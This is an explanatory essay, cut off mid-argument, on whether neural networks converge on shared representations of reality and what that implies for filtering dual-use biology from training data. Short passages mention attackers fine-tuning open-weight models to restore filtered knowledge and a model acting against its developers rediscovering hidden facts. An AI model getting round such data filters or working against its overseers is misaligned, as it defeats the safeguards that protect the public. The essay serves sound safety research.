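# Do capable learning systems converge on the same truths whatever they are trained on, and what follows for filtering training data?

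## What it means for learning systems to agree about the world

Neural networks are computer programs that learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Researchers often find that two networks trained separately on different examples sort the world in similar ways. Both may treat a wolf as closer to a dog than to a jellyfish, although nobody programmed them to do so. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, took such findings as a sign that networks are converging to a shared statistical model of reality. Other researchers dispute this. The disagreement matters in practice because developers sometimes try to keep a model from learning about a subject by leaving that subject out of its training data.

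Suppose one language model trains on a large library, and another of the same design trains on the same library with every book on virology removed. The second library still has histories of vaccination, farmers' accounts of sick herds, textbooks on cells and proteins, and newspaper reports about quarantine. Will the two models believe the same things, in the thin sense that they give the same answers to the same questions? A strong enough learner might work out from the remaining books that something smaller than a bacterium passes from one sick animal to the next. It seems much less likely to work out the exact mutation that one laboratory found in one strain, since little else in the library depends on it. In *Universality*, a set of teaching notes, Yao and Feucht (2024) connect the study of convergence to this problem by asking whether a model could piece together the synthesis of pathogens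 after its developers had removed that information from the training set. A model that did so would be using out-of-context inference, which means working out a fact that no training document states from hints spread over many documents.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested a real version of the two libraries in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several language models of identical design, one on an unfiltered corpus and others on the same corpus without the documents their filter had flagged for dual-use biology, which can serve both medicine and weapons. The filtered models did poorly on questions about that biology, and the team observed no loss in unrelated abilities. In this case, then, the two libraries led to different knowledge. However, the models were small, and the team did not train them to compete even with the best models of their size, so it remains open what a much stronger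 model would learn from the same filtered corpus.

### From corpus to representation

A training corpus is the collection of text, images or other data from which a model learns. For a modern language model, it contains hundreds of millions of documents or more. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and longest phase, the model receives a stretch of text and computes a probability for every possible next token. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its computation, so that the token that actually came next gets a slightly higher probability. O'Brien and colleagues repeated this process over 500 billion tokens to set 6.9 billion parameters. They then added a shorter phase of 50 billion tokens, known as annealing or midtraining, with a larger share of instructive and specialised text.

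Post-training comes later and shapes how the model answers and acts. Developers typically train the model on examples of good replies, reward the replies that human or automatic judges prefer, and teach it to refuse some requests. The finished model retains only the corpus's effect on its parameters, so nobody can directly look up what it has learnt.

One can, however, look at what the network computes. Each layer of a network turns the numbers it receives from the layer below into a new list of numbers. The list that an input produces at a given layer is called the input's representation, or embedding. Mathematically, a representation is a function *f* that assigns to each input *x* a list of *n* numbers, which can be pictured as the coordinates of a point in *n*-dimensional space. Inputs that the model treats alike lie close together. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge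 On How They Encode Reality* (2026) gives the example of "dog", which in a language model lies relatively near "pet", "bark" and "furry" and farther from "molasses".

### Comparing two models by their neighbours

The coordinates of two models have no common meaning. The twelfth number in one model's list need not correspond to the twelfth number in the other's, because training starts from random values and nothing fixes which position carries which feature. The lists may not even have the same length. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) describes several changes that researchers commonly regard as harmless, among them reordering the positions, rotating the cloud of points, and enlarging it evenly. All three change the numbers but leave each point's nearest neighbours the same.

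Researchers therefore compare relations within one model to relations within the other. Huh and colleagues describe each model by its kernel, a table of how similar the model makes each pair of inputs: *K*(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ) = ⟨*f*(*x*ᵢ), *f*(*x*ⱼ)⟩. The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which multiplies the two lists position by position and adds up the results. Researchers can then compare the two models' tables, even when one model takes only images and the other only text, provided that each image has a caption. The vision model gets the image, the language model gets the caption, and the pair counts as one item.

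Huh and colleagues rely most on the mutual nearest-neighbour score. For each item, they list the *k* items closest to it in model A and the *k* closest in model B, count how many appear on both lists, and divide by *k*. The score is the average over all items and runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose the items are five animals, *k* is 2, and each model represents an animal by two numbers. The numbers below are invented, and "closest" means at the shortest straight-line distance.

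| Item | Position in A | Position in B | Two nearest in A | Two nearest in B | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (0, 0) | (−50, 10) | wolf, cat | cat, wolf | 2 of 2 |
| cat | (0, 2) | (−50, 20) | dog, wolf | dog, wolf | 2 of 2 |
| wolf | (1, 0) | (−20, 10) | dog, cat | shark, dog | 1 of 2 |
| shark | (2, 7) | (0, 10) | jellyfish, cat | wolf, jellyfish | 1 of 2 |
| jellyfish | (3, 9) | (20, 40) | shark, cat | shark, wolf | 1 of 2 |

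In model A the wolf lies 1 unit from the dog, about 2.2 from the cat and about 7.1 from the shark, so its two nearest neighbours are the dog and the cat. In model B it lies 20 units from the shark, 30 from the dog and about 31.6 from the cat, so its two nearest neighbours are the shark and the dog. Only the dog is on both lists, so the wolf contributes ½. The overall score is (1 + 1 + ½ + ½ + ½) ÷ 5 = 0.7. The models largely agree on which items are close together, even though their coordinates look nothing alike. They disagree about the wolf, which A places with the domestic animals and B places nearest to the shark, another large predator.

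With so few items, much of the 0.7 score is due to chance. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, prove that two unrelated models score *k*/(*n* − 1) on average, where *n* is the number of items. For five animals and *k* = 2, that is 2/4, or 0.5. Huh and colleagues compared vision models with language models using *k* = 10 and 1,024 captioned pictures, for which the formula gives about 0.01. They also scaled all lists to the same length first, so that ranking by inner product or by distance gives the same neighbours.

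The score doesn't depend on how far away the neighbours are, or on their order. Other measures do use distances, and *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that different criteria of agreement can lead to different conclusions about the same hypothesis.

### Four things that could converge

Agreement between the two library models could mean that their outputs match, their representations are similar, they contain the same particular facts, or they behave in the same way. Researchers have to establish each of these separately.

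Two networks can give the same outputs even when their representations, the lists of numbers they compute internally, are quite different, as Klabunde and colleagues explain. Similarly, two people may both answer 400 when asked for 25 times 16, one by long multiplication and the other by noticing that four 25s make a hundred. It is safer to infer from different outputs that the representations differ, because they must differ at some layer unless the last step of the computation explains the whole difference.

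Similar representations do not show which facts a model contains. Both models in the toy example place the shark near the jellyfish, but the score of 0.7 does not measure whether either model can state that sharks have no bones. A larger test has the same limit. Comparing neighbours among a thousand captioned pictures shows which scenes and objects two models treat as alike, but those pictures may include very little about a subject missing from one library. The two library models could therefore agree closely on landscapes and animals even if one contained almost no facts about viruses.

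To find out whether a model knows particular facts, researchers have to test it on them. O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, a public test that experts wrote about biology that is related to biological threats but harmless in itself. One question is about which mutations arose when a strain of bird flu spread through the air between mammals. Each question has four possible answers, so blind guessing would score about 25%.

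Models can also agree or differ in behaviour, which is what they do with what they have learnt: whether they help, refuse, flatter, take sides or mislead. In AI safety, alignment usually means that a model acts as its developers intend. Two models that know the same facts about tax law can differ in whether they help a user hide income. Models can also behave the same way but differ in knowledge. If a user asks two models for the recipe of a weapon and gets nothing useful from either, one may lack the recipe while the other knows it but refuses because of its post-training. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtered models with models in which they had suppressed the same biological knowledge by post-training methods. At first the two approaches performed about equally well, but when the team trained the models further on biological text, as an attacker might, the filtered models withstood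 more than ten times as much of it as the others.

### What developers filter for, and how

Filtering means removing documents, or parts of documents, from a training corpus because of their content. Quality filtering, the most common kind, removes spam, garbled pages and text of little use so that the model learns more from the same amount of computation. Filtering for dangerous knowledge is meant to keep a model from learning how to do something harmful, and it fails if the model can get the missing facts another way. Political filtering removes accounts of events or criticism that a government or a company does not want repeated. It affects both facts and opinions, and it can leave only one version of an event in the corpus.

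Some researchers also consider filtering text about AI itself, such as novels about machines that deceive their makers or online discussions of how an AI might seize power. They mainly worry that a model may imitate the behavior this text describes, rather than that it may learn secret information. Proof that capable models converge on the same facts would therefore weaken the case for filtering out dangerous knowledge, but leave the case for filtering text about AI largely unaffected.

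Filtering methods also differ, and the bluntest is to remove whole documents. O'Brien and colleagues flagged every document that contained at least two blocklisted terms, such as "pathogen". Their strong filter removed all the flagged documents, which made up 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of those in the later phase. They deliberately erred on the side of removing too much. In a weaker version, they sent the flagged documents from the later phase to a classifier, a small model trained on labelled examples to separate threat-related text from ordinary biology. This reduced the share removed in that phase to 4.96%.

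A developer can instead remove individual passages, for example by keeping a history of the First World War but cutting its pages on making poison gas. This preserves more useful text, but it requires a finer-grained detector, and the surrounding sentences may still hint at what was removed.

Upsampling means adding or repeating chosen material so that it makes up more of the corpus, without removing anything. In practice, removal and upsampling tend to go together, because removing some text raises the share of the rest. O'Brien and colleagues trained each of their models on 550 billion tokens, so the filtered models saw some of the remaining text twice. In the weaker version of the filtering, the team also replaced the removed documents with ones the classifier had approved, to keep the share of scientific text about the same.

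### Early history of comparing networks

Researchers began comparing separately trained networks in computer vision, some years before today's language models. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, joined the lower layers of one image-recognition network to the upper layers of another. The hybrids misclassified over 99% of the test images when the parts were joined directly. With a small trained layer between the parts, a hybrid that borrowed only its first layer misclassified 43%, as many as the intact network. A hybrid that borrowed five layers misclassified 50% if the donor had trained on the same collection of photographs, and 65% if the donor had trained on photographs of places. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four networks of one design on the same images from different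 random starting values. Each network classified just under 59% of test images correctly, and many of their internal features had near-perfect counterparts in the other networks, though some features appeared in one network and not in another. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, described two extremes: a "snowflakes" scenario, in which every successful network is different inside, and an "Anna Karenina" scenario, named after Tolstoy's remark on happy families, in which all successful networks arrive at roughly the same representations. Their experiments, all on images, favoured the Anna Karenina scenario. Networks that had learnt their features from unlabelled pictures could be joined to networks trained on labelled ones with little loss, and the early layers of a network trained only to tell animals from objects served almost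 as well as those of a network trained on ten separate classes. However, a successful join is weaker evidence of similarity than it seems, because *Model Stitching* (2023) found that a layer could also stand in for much earlier layers of the other network, which researchers had not expected it to resemble. Researchers still use the method, including in a comparison of seven models of atomic interactions described in Imperial College London's *Imperial study finds AI models share a common "language" for materials*. Huh and colleagues adopted the Anna Karenina scenario and made the stronger claim that the representation successful networks share reflects the reality behind their data.

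## The case that capable models converge on one model of reality

The Anna Karenina scenario holds that successful networks end up alike. Huh and colleagues' Platonic representation hypothesis adds that they converge on a statistical model of the events behind their training data. Cameras turn some events in the world (Z) into images (X), and people turn some into text (Y). Networks never receive Z itself, but images and text both carry traces of the same events, so the hypothesis predicts that networks trained on either will approach the same representation. This representation captures the joint distribution of events, meaning how probable each combination of events is. Dark clouds and rain, for example, occur together more often than dark clouds and sunburn. The "shared statistical model of reality" is therefore a model of which events tend to occur together, not a list of facts or laws.

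The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows that outside objects cast on the wall. Phillip Isola, the senior author, told Quanta Magazine that language and vision models come to agree "because they're both shadows of the same world". The team also relates the idea to convergent realism, the philosophical view that science is converging on truth. Under the hypothesis, models should become more similar as they grow and learn from more data and more tasks, so today's models may still differ a great deal.

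### Two experiments

If strong models trained on the same pictures resemble each other more than weak ones do, they may only have learnt the same quirks of those pictures. Similarity between models trained on different pictures is better evidence that they have learnt something about the world, and similarity between a model trained on pictures and one trained on text is better still. Huh and colleagues looked for both kinds of similarity.

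They first took 78 existing vision models. Seventeen were vision transformers, a design common in recent image models, and 61 were ResNets, an older design. Most of the ResNets had learnt from one of several dozen collections of real or synthetic pictures, and one was untrained. The team tested each model on 19 image-classification tasks and counted a task as solved if the model reached at least 80% of the best result among the 78. They then grouped the models by how many tasks they solved and computed the mutual nearest-neighbour score between models in the same group, using 1,000 photographs of scenes from the Places-365 collection and each photograph's ten nearest neighbours. Models in the groups that solved more tasks were more similar to one another than models in the weaker groups.

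Skill and similarity were therefore correlated in this sample, but skill may not have caused the similarity, because the weak and strong models probably also differed in their training data. For example, a network trained only on synthetic pictures may both classify photographs poorly and represent them unusually.

The second experiment compared vision models with language models on 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. The language models came from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. The vision models were transformers of several sizes, trained in different ways, such as classifying labelled photographs, filling in hidden parts of a picture, or matching pictures to text. The team measured a language model's skill by the average number of bits it needed to encode each byte of ordinary web text, since a model that predicts text well needs fewer. For each pair of models, they compared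 the layers of one with the layers of the other and kept the highest score.

Similarity between the language and vision models rose roughly linearly with the language models' skill at language modelling. Better vision models were also more similar to the language models. CLIP, a vision model trained on pictures and text together, scored higher than the other vision models, but its score fell after further training on image classification alone.

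The highest scores reached only about 0.16 out of 1, which means that two models share on average 1.6 of a picture's ten nearest neighbours. Chance would give about 0.1 shared neighbours, so the similarity is real by this measure, but most neighbours still differ. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a sign of major differences. Gröger and colleagues have since recalculated the results with a recalibrated measure.

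The trend also depends on looking at close neighbours. When the team used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the two models' complete tables of similarities, they found only a very weak trend. The trend became clearer as they considered fewer neighbours. They defend the narrower measure by arguing that it may not matter exactly how similar a model makes two unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates. That is reasonable if the question is whether models group related things together, but the experiment provides little evidence about how models arrange the groups relative to one another.

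Huh and colleagues also found that language models more similar to DINOv2, a vision model trained on unlabelled pictures, did better on a test of common sense and on school mathematics problems. As similarity increased, common-sense scores again rose roughly linearly, while mathematics scores stayed low at first and then rose steeply. A third factor, such as general quality of training, could explain both the similarity and the test results.

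Earlier work makes it more plausible that text carries information about how things look. Merullo and colleagues (2022) connected a vision model to a language model with a single linear map, and the combination could caption pictures and answer questions about them. Sharma and colleagues (2024) had language models trained only on text write code that draws pictures. A vision model trained on nothing but those drawings learnt decent representations.

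### Three pressures towards similarity

Huh and colleagues propose three reasons why more capable models should become more alike. One, which they call the multitask scaling hypothesis, is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. A network that only has to tell day from night can rely on the average brightness of a picture. If it must also tell horses from cows and judge how far away a car is, it needs information about shape, texture and depth. Each new task or training example rules out some representations that would otherwise have worked, so two networks that can do the same many tasks have less room to differ. The hypothesis applies to language models because predicting the next token amounts to many tasks at once. A model needs quite different information to continue a recipe, a proof and a football report.

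For this to work, the networks' tasks can differ but must depend on some of the same features of the world. Otherwise, each network's tasks could restrict it to a different set of representations.

The capacity hypothesis holds that larger networks are more likely than smaller ones to converge on the same representation. It assumes that a given way of training has one best representation. A small network may be unable to compute it and settle for an approximation, and two small networks of different design may reach different approximations. A larger network can compute more functions, so it is more likely to come close to the best representation. Two large networks would then end up with similar representations even if their designs differ. The argument also assumes that training can find the best representation and, for networks with different training objectives, that those objectives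 have similar best solutions.

However, a larger network can also fit the same data in more ways. By itself, this could make large networks differ more internally, even if they all gave the right answers. Huh and colleagues answer with the simplicity bias hypothesis, which holds that deep networks tend towards simple solutions, and more strongly as they get larger. Developers often encourage this tendency, for instance with weight decay, which keeps the parameters small, but earlier studies suggest that it exists even without such encouragement. If Huh and colleagues are right that it strengthens with size, large networks will tend to arrive at the same simple solution even though many complicated ones also fit the data.

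The argument that larger models converge depends heavily on this last step, since without it greater capacity could just as well lead to greater variety. The three hypotheses plausibly explain the trend, but the team's experiments don't show how much each contributes, because none of them varies the range of tasks, the size of the network or the bias towards simplicity while holding the other two fixed.

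### The mathematical argument

Networks could become alike without reflecting the world, for example if they all made the same error. Huh and colleagues therefore describe an idealised world in which they can prove that certain learners arrive at the same representation, and that it describes the events behind the data.

The world consists of a sequence of separate events, *z*₁ to *z*ₜ, drawn from an unknown probability distribution. An observation function turns each event into a picture, a word or another measurement. The function is deterministic, so the same event always produces the same measurement. It is also one-to-one, so two different events never produce the same measurement and no information is lost.

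The learner in this world is a contrastive learner, a common type of network that trains by comparing pairs of observations. Some pairs are genuine, meaning that the two observations occurred close together in time, and the others are random combinations. The network gives each observation *x* a representation *f*(*x*) and is trained to make the inner product ⟨*f*(*a*), *f*(*b*)⟩ high when *a* and *b* are likely to be a genuine pair and low when they are not.

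Let *P*(*a*, *b*) be the probability that a genuine pair consists of *a* and *b*, and let *P*(*a*) and *P*(*b*) be the probabilities of each observation on its own. A random pair consists of *a* and *b* with probability *P*(*a*)*P*(*b*). If a share *p* of all pairs is genuine, the best possible learner has inner products equal to the logarithm of the odds that a pair is genuine:

⟨*f*(*a*), *f*(*b*)⟩ = log [*p* · *P*(*a*, *b*) / ((1 − *p*) · *P*(*a*)*P*(*b*))]

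This logarithm splits into two parts:

⟨*f*(*a*), *f*(*b*)⟩ = log [*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*)*P*(*b*))] + log [*p* / (1 − *p*)]

The first part is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of *a* and *b*, which compares how often they occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated. PMI is zero when they are unrelated, positive when they occur together more often than unrelated things would, and negative when they do so less often. The second part is a constant that depends only on the mix of genuine and random pairs.

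Suppose there are only three events: rain (10% of events), an open umbrella (10%) and sunshine (80%). The table below uses invented figures and base-2 logarithms. Two thirds of the learner's pairs are genuine, so the constant is log(2/3 ÷ 1/3) = 1.

| Pair | Share of genuine pairs | Share if unrelated | Ratio | PMI | Best inner product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rain, umbrella | 0.04 | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
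| rain, sunshine | 0.01 | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | 1/8 | −3 | −2 |
| rain, rain | 0.05 | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 5 | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| sunshine, sunshine | 0.78 | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.3 |

Rain and umbrellas occur together four times as often as they would if they were unrelated, which gives a PMI of 2. Genuine pairs are already twice as common as random ones, so the odds that this pair is genuine are 8 to 1, and the base-2 logarithm of 8 is 3. The learner therefore places rain near umbrellas and far from sunshine.

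Suppose one learner receives only photographs of these events and another receives only the words "rain", "umbrella" and "sunshine". Each event has exactly one photograph and one word, so the photographs of rain and of an umbrella occur together exactly as often as the two words do. The probabilities in the table and the PMI values therefore stay the same. The learners may use different coordinates, but apart from a constant they have the same kernel, the table of inner products between all pairs of items. That kernel describes the events themselves, although the learners received only photographs or words.

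Real networks do not meet all the assumptions of this proof. Inner products can match PMI exactly only if the probabilities are smooth enough, and Huh and colleagues call their own sufficient condition somewhat strict, although they think an approximate match would be enough. The proof covers contrastive learners, but most language models learn by predicting the next token. Huh and colleagues cite other work suggesting that predictive learners pick up similar relations, and they present PMI as only one candidate for what networks converge on. PMI is also limited because it measures which pairs of events tend to occur together, while many facts about the world involve longer chains of events or the difference between cause and coincidence.

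### Colour in pictures and in text

Huh and colleagues used colour to test whether real data behave like the idealised world. They sampled 300,000 pairs of pixels, at most four pixels apart, from small photographs and calculated the PMI of every pair of colours. They then arranged the colours as points in three-dimensional space, treating a high PMI as closeness. For text, they put each of 20 colour words into short sentences such as "This color is red" and used two language models' representations of the sentences to arrange the words in the same way. One model was trained with a contrastive method and the other by predicting missing words.

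They compared these arrangements with CIELAB, a colour space designed so that equal distances correspond to roughly equal differences to the human eye. They rotated, flipped, moved and rescaled the arrangements to fit, and found that the pictures, the text and the human colour space all gave roughly the same layout. The language models had learned something from text alone about how colours look. The study follows earlier work on colour words by Abdou and colleagues (2021), who had also found that larger models matched human perception more closely.

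The study makes the mathematical argument more believable, but colour is an easy case because it has only a few dimensions and people mention colours often. The arrangement for pictures also comes from counting neighbouring pixels, not from a trained vision network. The study therefore shows that the statistics of images and text contain the same structure for colour, and that language models learn it from text. It doesn't show that two networks trained on complicated data would learn the same structure for subjects that people rarely write about.

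### The conditions that the authors attach

The proof's most demanding condition is that observations be one-to-one. A description of a total solar eclipse leaves out much of what it is like to see one, and Huh and colleagues ask how any image could convey the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech". Two models that receive fundamentally different information can't converge to the same representation. They therefore suggest a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which two models become similar only up to a limit that depends on each model's capacity and on how much information their data share.

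They tested this with pictures that had very detailed descriptions. They used a language model to shorten the descriptions to various lengths, then measured how similar language models' representations of each version were to vision models' representations of the pictures. Longer descriptions gave higher scores, so some of the gap between 0.16 and 1 may be due to short descriptions that leave out most of what a picture shows.

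Alexei Efros of the University of California, Berkeley, who has advised three of the four authors, draws the opposite lesson from the limits of captions. He pointed out to Quanta Magazine that Wikipedia's pictures and captions contain very similar information by design, while most things people encounter are harder to translate from one form into another. He gave the example of a museum's catalogue, which is no substitute for seeing the art. In the same article, Isola argued that finding what models have in common explains more than studying how they differ. Their disagreement is partly about what deserves study, but Efros's objection also limits what can be concluded from the experiment, because captioned pictures make similarity between images and text easier to find.

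The hypothesis is also limited to systems that have to do well at many tasks. A system that predicts the shapes of proteins and one that keeps a car in its lane may have little in common, and either may do best with a shortcut that reflects nothing outside its own task. Even among systems with many tasks, Huh and colleagues say, convergence has gone further in some fields than in others. It lags in robotics, where slow, expensive hardware limits the amount and variety of training data and researchers have no standard way to represent the state of the world.

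The paper also mentions a reason for similarity that has little to do with reality. AI researchers share tastes and use the same kinds of computer chips, and many of them want systems that reason as people do. Models might resemble each other because the people who build them make similar choices, even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

Finally, the data have to be diverse and preserve enough information about the world. Under that condition, Huh and colleagues expect larger models to make fewer false statements. Earlier work had found that large models can exaggerate the biases in their training data, and here the team expects only that larger models will reflect those biases more accurately. Suppose that a corpus calls engineers "he" in 90% of cases, while 80% of real engineers are men. A weak model might write "he" every time, and a stronger one might do so 90% of the time,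 which matches the corpus but still overstates the share of engineers who are men.

### Translating between models without paired examples

If two models arrange the same things in the same way, it should be possible to match their representations without knowing in advance which ones correspond. Someone could similarly match the towns on two unlabelled maps of the same country by comparing the distances between them. Huh and colleagues named this kind of matching as a likely consequence of convergence. Jha, Zhang and colleagues tested it in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), using text embedding models, which turn a whole passage into a single embedding.

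They call their claim the Strong Platonic Representation Hypothesis. It holds that one can learn to translate between two networks' representations without any matched pairs, even if the networks have different designs and training sets, as long as they share a training objective and the same kind of data. The claim is stronger than the original hypothesis because it requires a working translator, but narrower because it leaves out the comparison between images and text.

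Their method, vec2vec, starts with a million embeddings from one model and a million from another, made from different passages. It trains a network, the translator, to turn the first model's embeddings into ones that could have come from the second. It also trains another network to tell translated embeddings from real ones, and the translator improves until that network can no longer do so reliably. This alone wouldn't guarantee that translation preserves meaning, so the team added further requirements. An embedding translated into the other model's space and back must end up close to where it started, and embeddings that were similar before translation must remain similar afterwards. When the team removed any one of these components, the translator failed.

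To test it, they translated a passage's embedding and looked for the nearest among 8,192 real embeddings from the second model. For pairs of models built on different underlying networks, the nearest embedding belonged to the correct passage 82% to 100% of the time, depending on the pair. Without translation, the success rate was close to zero. The translated embeddings also kept enough meaning for the team to extract some information from up to 80% of a small sample of company emails.

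These results go beyond the mutual nearest-neighbour score because a translator that has no matched pairs must rely on the overall shape of each model's cloud of points, and a few shared neighbours would not be enough. In *mini-vec2vec*, Dar (2025) found that an even simpler translation works. The method divides each cloud into clusters, matches clusters that have similar relations to the other clusters in their own cloud, and then looks for a linear map, close to a rotation, that lays one cloud over the other. It needed about 60,000 embeddings instead of two million, ran on an ordinary processor, and equalled or improved on the results of vec2vec, which Dar describes as computationally demanding and unstable. A rotation leaves all distances unchanged, so if something close to a rotation suffices, the two clouds must already have much the same shape.

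The shared shape was clearest for the kind of text the translator had trained on, questions with answers from Wikipedia. On patient records, the success rate for translating between models with different underlying networks ranged from 1% to 60%. When Jha and colleagues translated between text models and CLIP, it ranged from almost zero to 72%. Both clouds also came from English passages of the same type, and all the text models had learnt to do the same job. The experiments are therefore strong evidence that similar training leads to similar representations, but weaker evidence that models converge when they learn different things in different ways.

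In *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026) return to the comparison between images and text. They accept that recent work has weakened the evidence from shared neighbours, and propose comparing directions instead. They took the step from one representation to another, such as from "cat" to "dog", in each of two models and checked whether the two steps pointed the same way. Because each model has its own coordinates, they first standardised the representations, then used matched examples to find one rotation, possibly with a reflection, for each pair of models. They measured agreement on other examples by the cosine of the angle between the two steps, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated directions.

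They applied this to 25 vision models and 19 language models. For steps between concepts, the average agreement score was 0.91 between two language models, 0.73 between two vision models, and 0.49 between a vision model and a language model. Untrained networks scored close to zero, so the agreement comes from what the models learn. Agreement was lower for steps between individual captioned pictures than for steps between concepts, each of which is an average over many examples. They also found that part of each model doesn't match the others, and they connect this part with the model's special abilities, such as sensitivity to what captions describe in CLIP or to fine visual detail in another model. On this evidence, training on images and training on text lead to partly similar relations between broad concepts, but the agreement is much weaker than between two language models.

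### World models and brains

A world model predicts how a scene will change after an action, for instance how a rope will lie after a robot pulls one end. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked whether learning to predict the same scenes makes such models alike. They built seven models for each of five simulated tasks, including navigating a maze and moving a rope. Each model used a different fixed vision network to process images, with a predictor trained on top. They measured how similar the other predictors became during training to the one that planned best overall.

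Predictors whose vision networks had learnt in quite different ways became more similar to the reference in most tasks. Similarity usually dropped at the start of training and then rose again, so the predictors did not simply inherit it from the vision networks. The predictor built on a ResNet, however, stayed far from the others. With longer training, similarity sometimes rose, sometimes fell and sometimes levelled off. It was also partly independent of how well the models planned, which fits poorly with the idea that greater skill drives convergence.

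The team also joined the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another through a small trained connection. In the maze task, the hybrids still succeeded in 72% to 90% of attempts. In a harder task that required getting past a wall, one hybrid of two good planners succeeded in 62% of attempts, but hybrids that began with the layers of a weaker planner almost always failed. Predicting the same world can thus make representations partly interchangeable, though the design of the vision network also mattered in these experiments.

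Brains are a more distant comparison because nobody designed them and they don't learn from a text corpus. Huh and colleagues suggest that brains and networks face the same problem of finding the structure in images, sounds and language, so they should reach similar solutions. Researchers have begun to apply methods for studying networks to brain data. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) describes a method that uses only neural recordings to recover a representational space shared by different people's brains. *The Platonic Brain* (2026) compares models trained on electrical recordings from the scalp with one another and with vision and language models.

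Most of the evidence so far compares brains with language models. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 25 studies that used functional magnetic resonance imaging, which measures brain activity through blood flow. "Alignment" here means similarity of representations. In most of these studies, people and a model received the same story, text or film, and the researchers tested how well a linear map could predict the brain activity from the model's representations. The reviewers reasoned that if the hypothesis is right, whatever makes models more similar to each other should also make them more similar to brains.

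They conclude that the evidence generally, but not uniformly, supports this. Models trained on several kinds of data, such as text with images or video with sound, usually predicted brain activity better than models trained on one kind. The evidence for training on a wider range of tasks was mixed. Aw and colleagues found that training on many kinds of written instructions improved predictions of brain activity by 6% on average, while Gao and colleagues found no significant benefit after accounting for model size.

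The results on size are also divided. Antonello and colleagues found that the prediction improved steadily with the logarithm of model size. Lin and colleagues pointed out that larger models produce longer lists of numbers, which makes it easier to fit any data. When they corrected for this, the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed. Hosseini and colleagues found that a model trained on 100 million words, a realistic amount for a developing child, came close to the highest similarity to the brain. Models trained on billions of words were better at predicting text but no more similar to the brain.

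## What convergence would mean for filtering: the case on each side

Huh and colleagues do not discuss filtering. Their hypothesis counts against it only if one adds further premises. The full argument that filtering is futile has four:

1. Capable models converge on one model of the world.
2. The fact that a developer removes belongs to that model.
3. The remaining data imply the fact.
4. A capable learner will in practice draw the inference.

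If all four are true, removing a fact from the training data will not keep a capable model from learning it.

Huh and colleagues hold a version of premise 1. They suggest that a corpus containing the entire internet and all scientific measurements should leave very few ways to represent the world, and that any remaining errors would concern things nobody could predict. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) raise premises 3 and 4 as a possibility in *Connecting the Dots*. They point out that even if a developer deletes every statement of a dangerous fact, descriptions of standard laboratory procedures may still contain indirect evidence for it. Their models sometimes succeeded at out-of-context inference in artificial tasks, but unreliably, and they leave open how much this matters in practice.

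Premises 3 and 4 would be enough on their own. If the data left after filtering imply a fact and the learner draws the inference, it learns that fact even if models disagree about everything else. Convergence is mainly a reason to expect this to happen often. If models trained on very different data arrive at the same picture of the world, many different datasets must contain enough information to reconstruct it.

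How much a learner can infer about a missing fact from the remaining texts depends on the fact. In 1871 Dmitri Mendeleev noticed a gap in his periodic table and predicted an unknown element with an atomic weight of about 68. Chemists found the element four years later, and its atomic weight is 69.7. A learner whose chemistry library lacked every mention of this element could repeat Mendeleev's reasoning, but it could not work out that the element would be named gallium, because nothing else in chemistry depends on the name.

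A fact can follow from the data without anyone having inferred it. The rules of chess determine whether White can force a win, but nobody knows the answer. A model might make an inference during training, as its parameters adjust to many documents, or later, by reasoning step by step when answering a question. Treutlein and colleagues studied inference during training, which is harder to monitor because nobody writes the conclusion down.

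### Strong, middle and weak forms

The strong form of the claim, that a capable enough learner will reach the same facts whatever it trains on, seems to have no serious defender. The limits that Huh and colleagues set on their own hypothesis rule this form out. For example, a model trained only on records of chess games will never learn how influenza spreads, however large it is.

The middle form requires data that are rich enough. Huh and colleagues hold this view about representations, but do not claim it for each particular fact. The middle form risks being trivially true. If "rich enough" means only that the data imply the fact, an ideal learner can recover it, and the real dispute is whether a given corpus is still rich enough after filtering.

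According to the weak form, filtering only makes the knowledge harder to get. Kyle O'Brien, first author on *Deep Ignorance*, holds a view of this kind. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, he writes that aggressive filtering may work for a time but will stop working as models become more capable. He is writing about open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. An attacker can train such a model further on the missing material or paste it into the prompt. Neither method depends on convergence, because the attacker supplies the facts and the model does not have to infer them.

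Filtering can still be worthwhile if the weak form is true, because delay can be useful, just as a lock that delays a burglar for an hour is useful if the police arrive in ten minutes. The value of the delay also depends on the threat. Yao and Feucht suggest that inference from scattered hints may matter less if the worry is that people will extract dangerous information from a model, and more if the worry is that a model acting against its developers might rediscover something they had hidden from it.

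### The case for futility

The best argument for the middle form is that pretraining rewards anything that improves next-token prediction. Suppose a filter removes every statement that a certain virus spreads through the air. The corpus still includes hospital rules about masks, reports of outbreaks among people who shared a room but never touched, and engineers' advice on ventilation. A model predicts these documents a little better if it represents the virus as airborne, so training pushes it towards the removed fact. This push is stronger when more of the remaining corpus depends on the fact.

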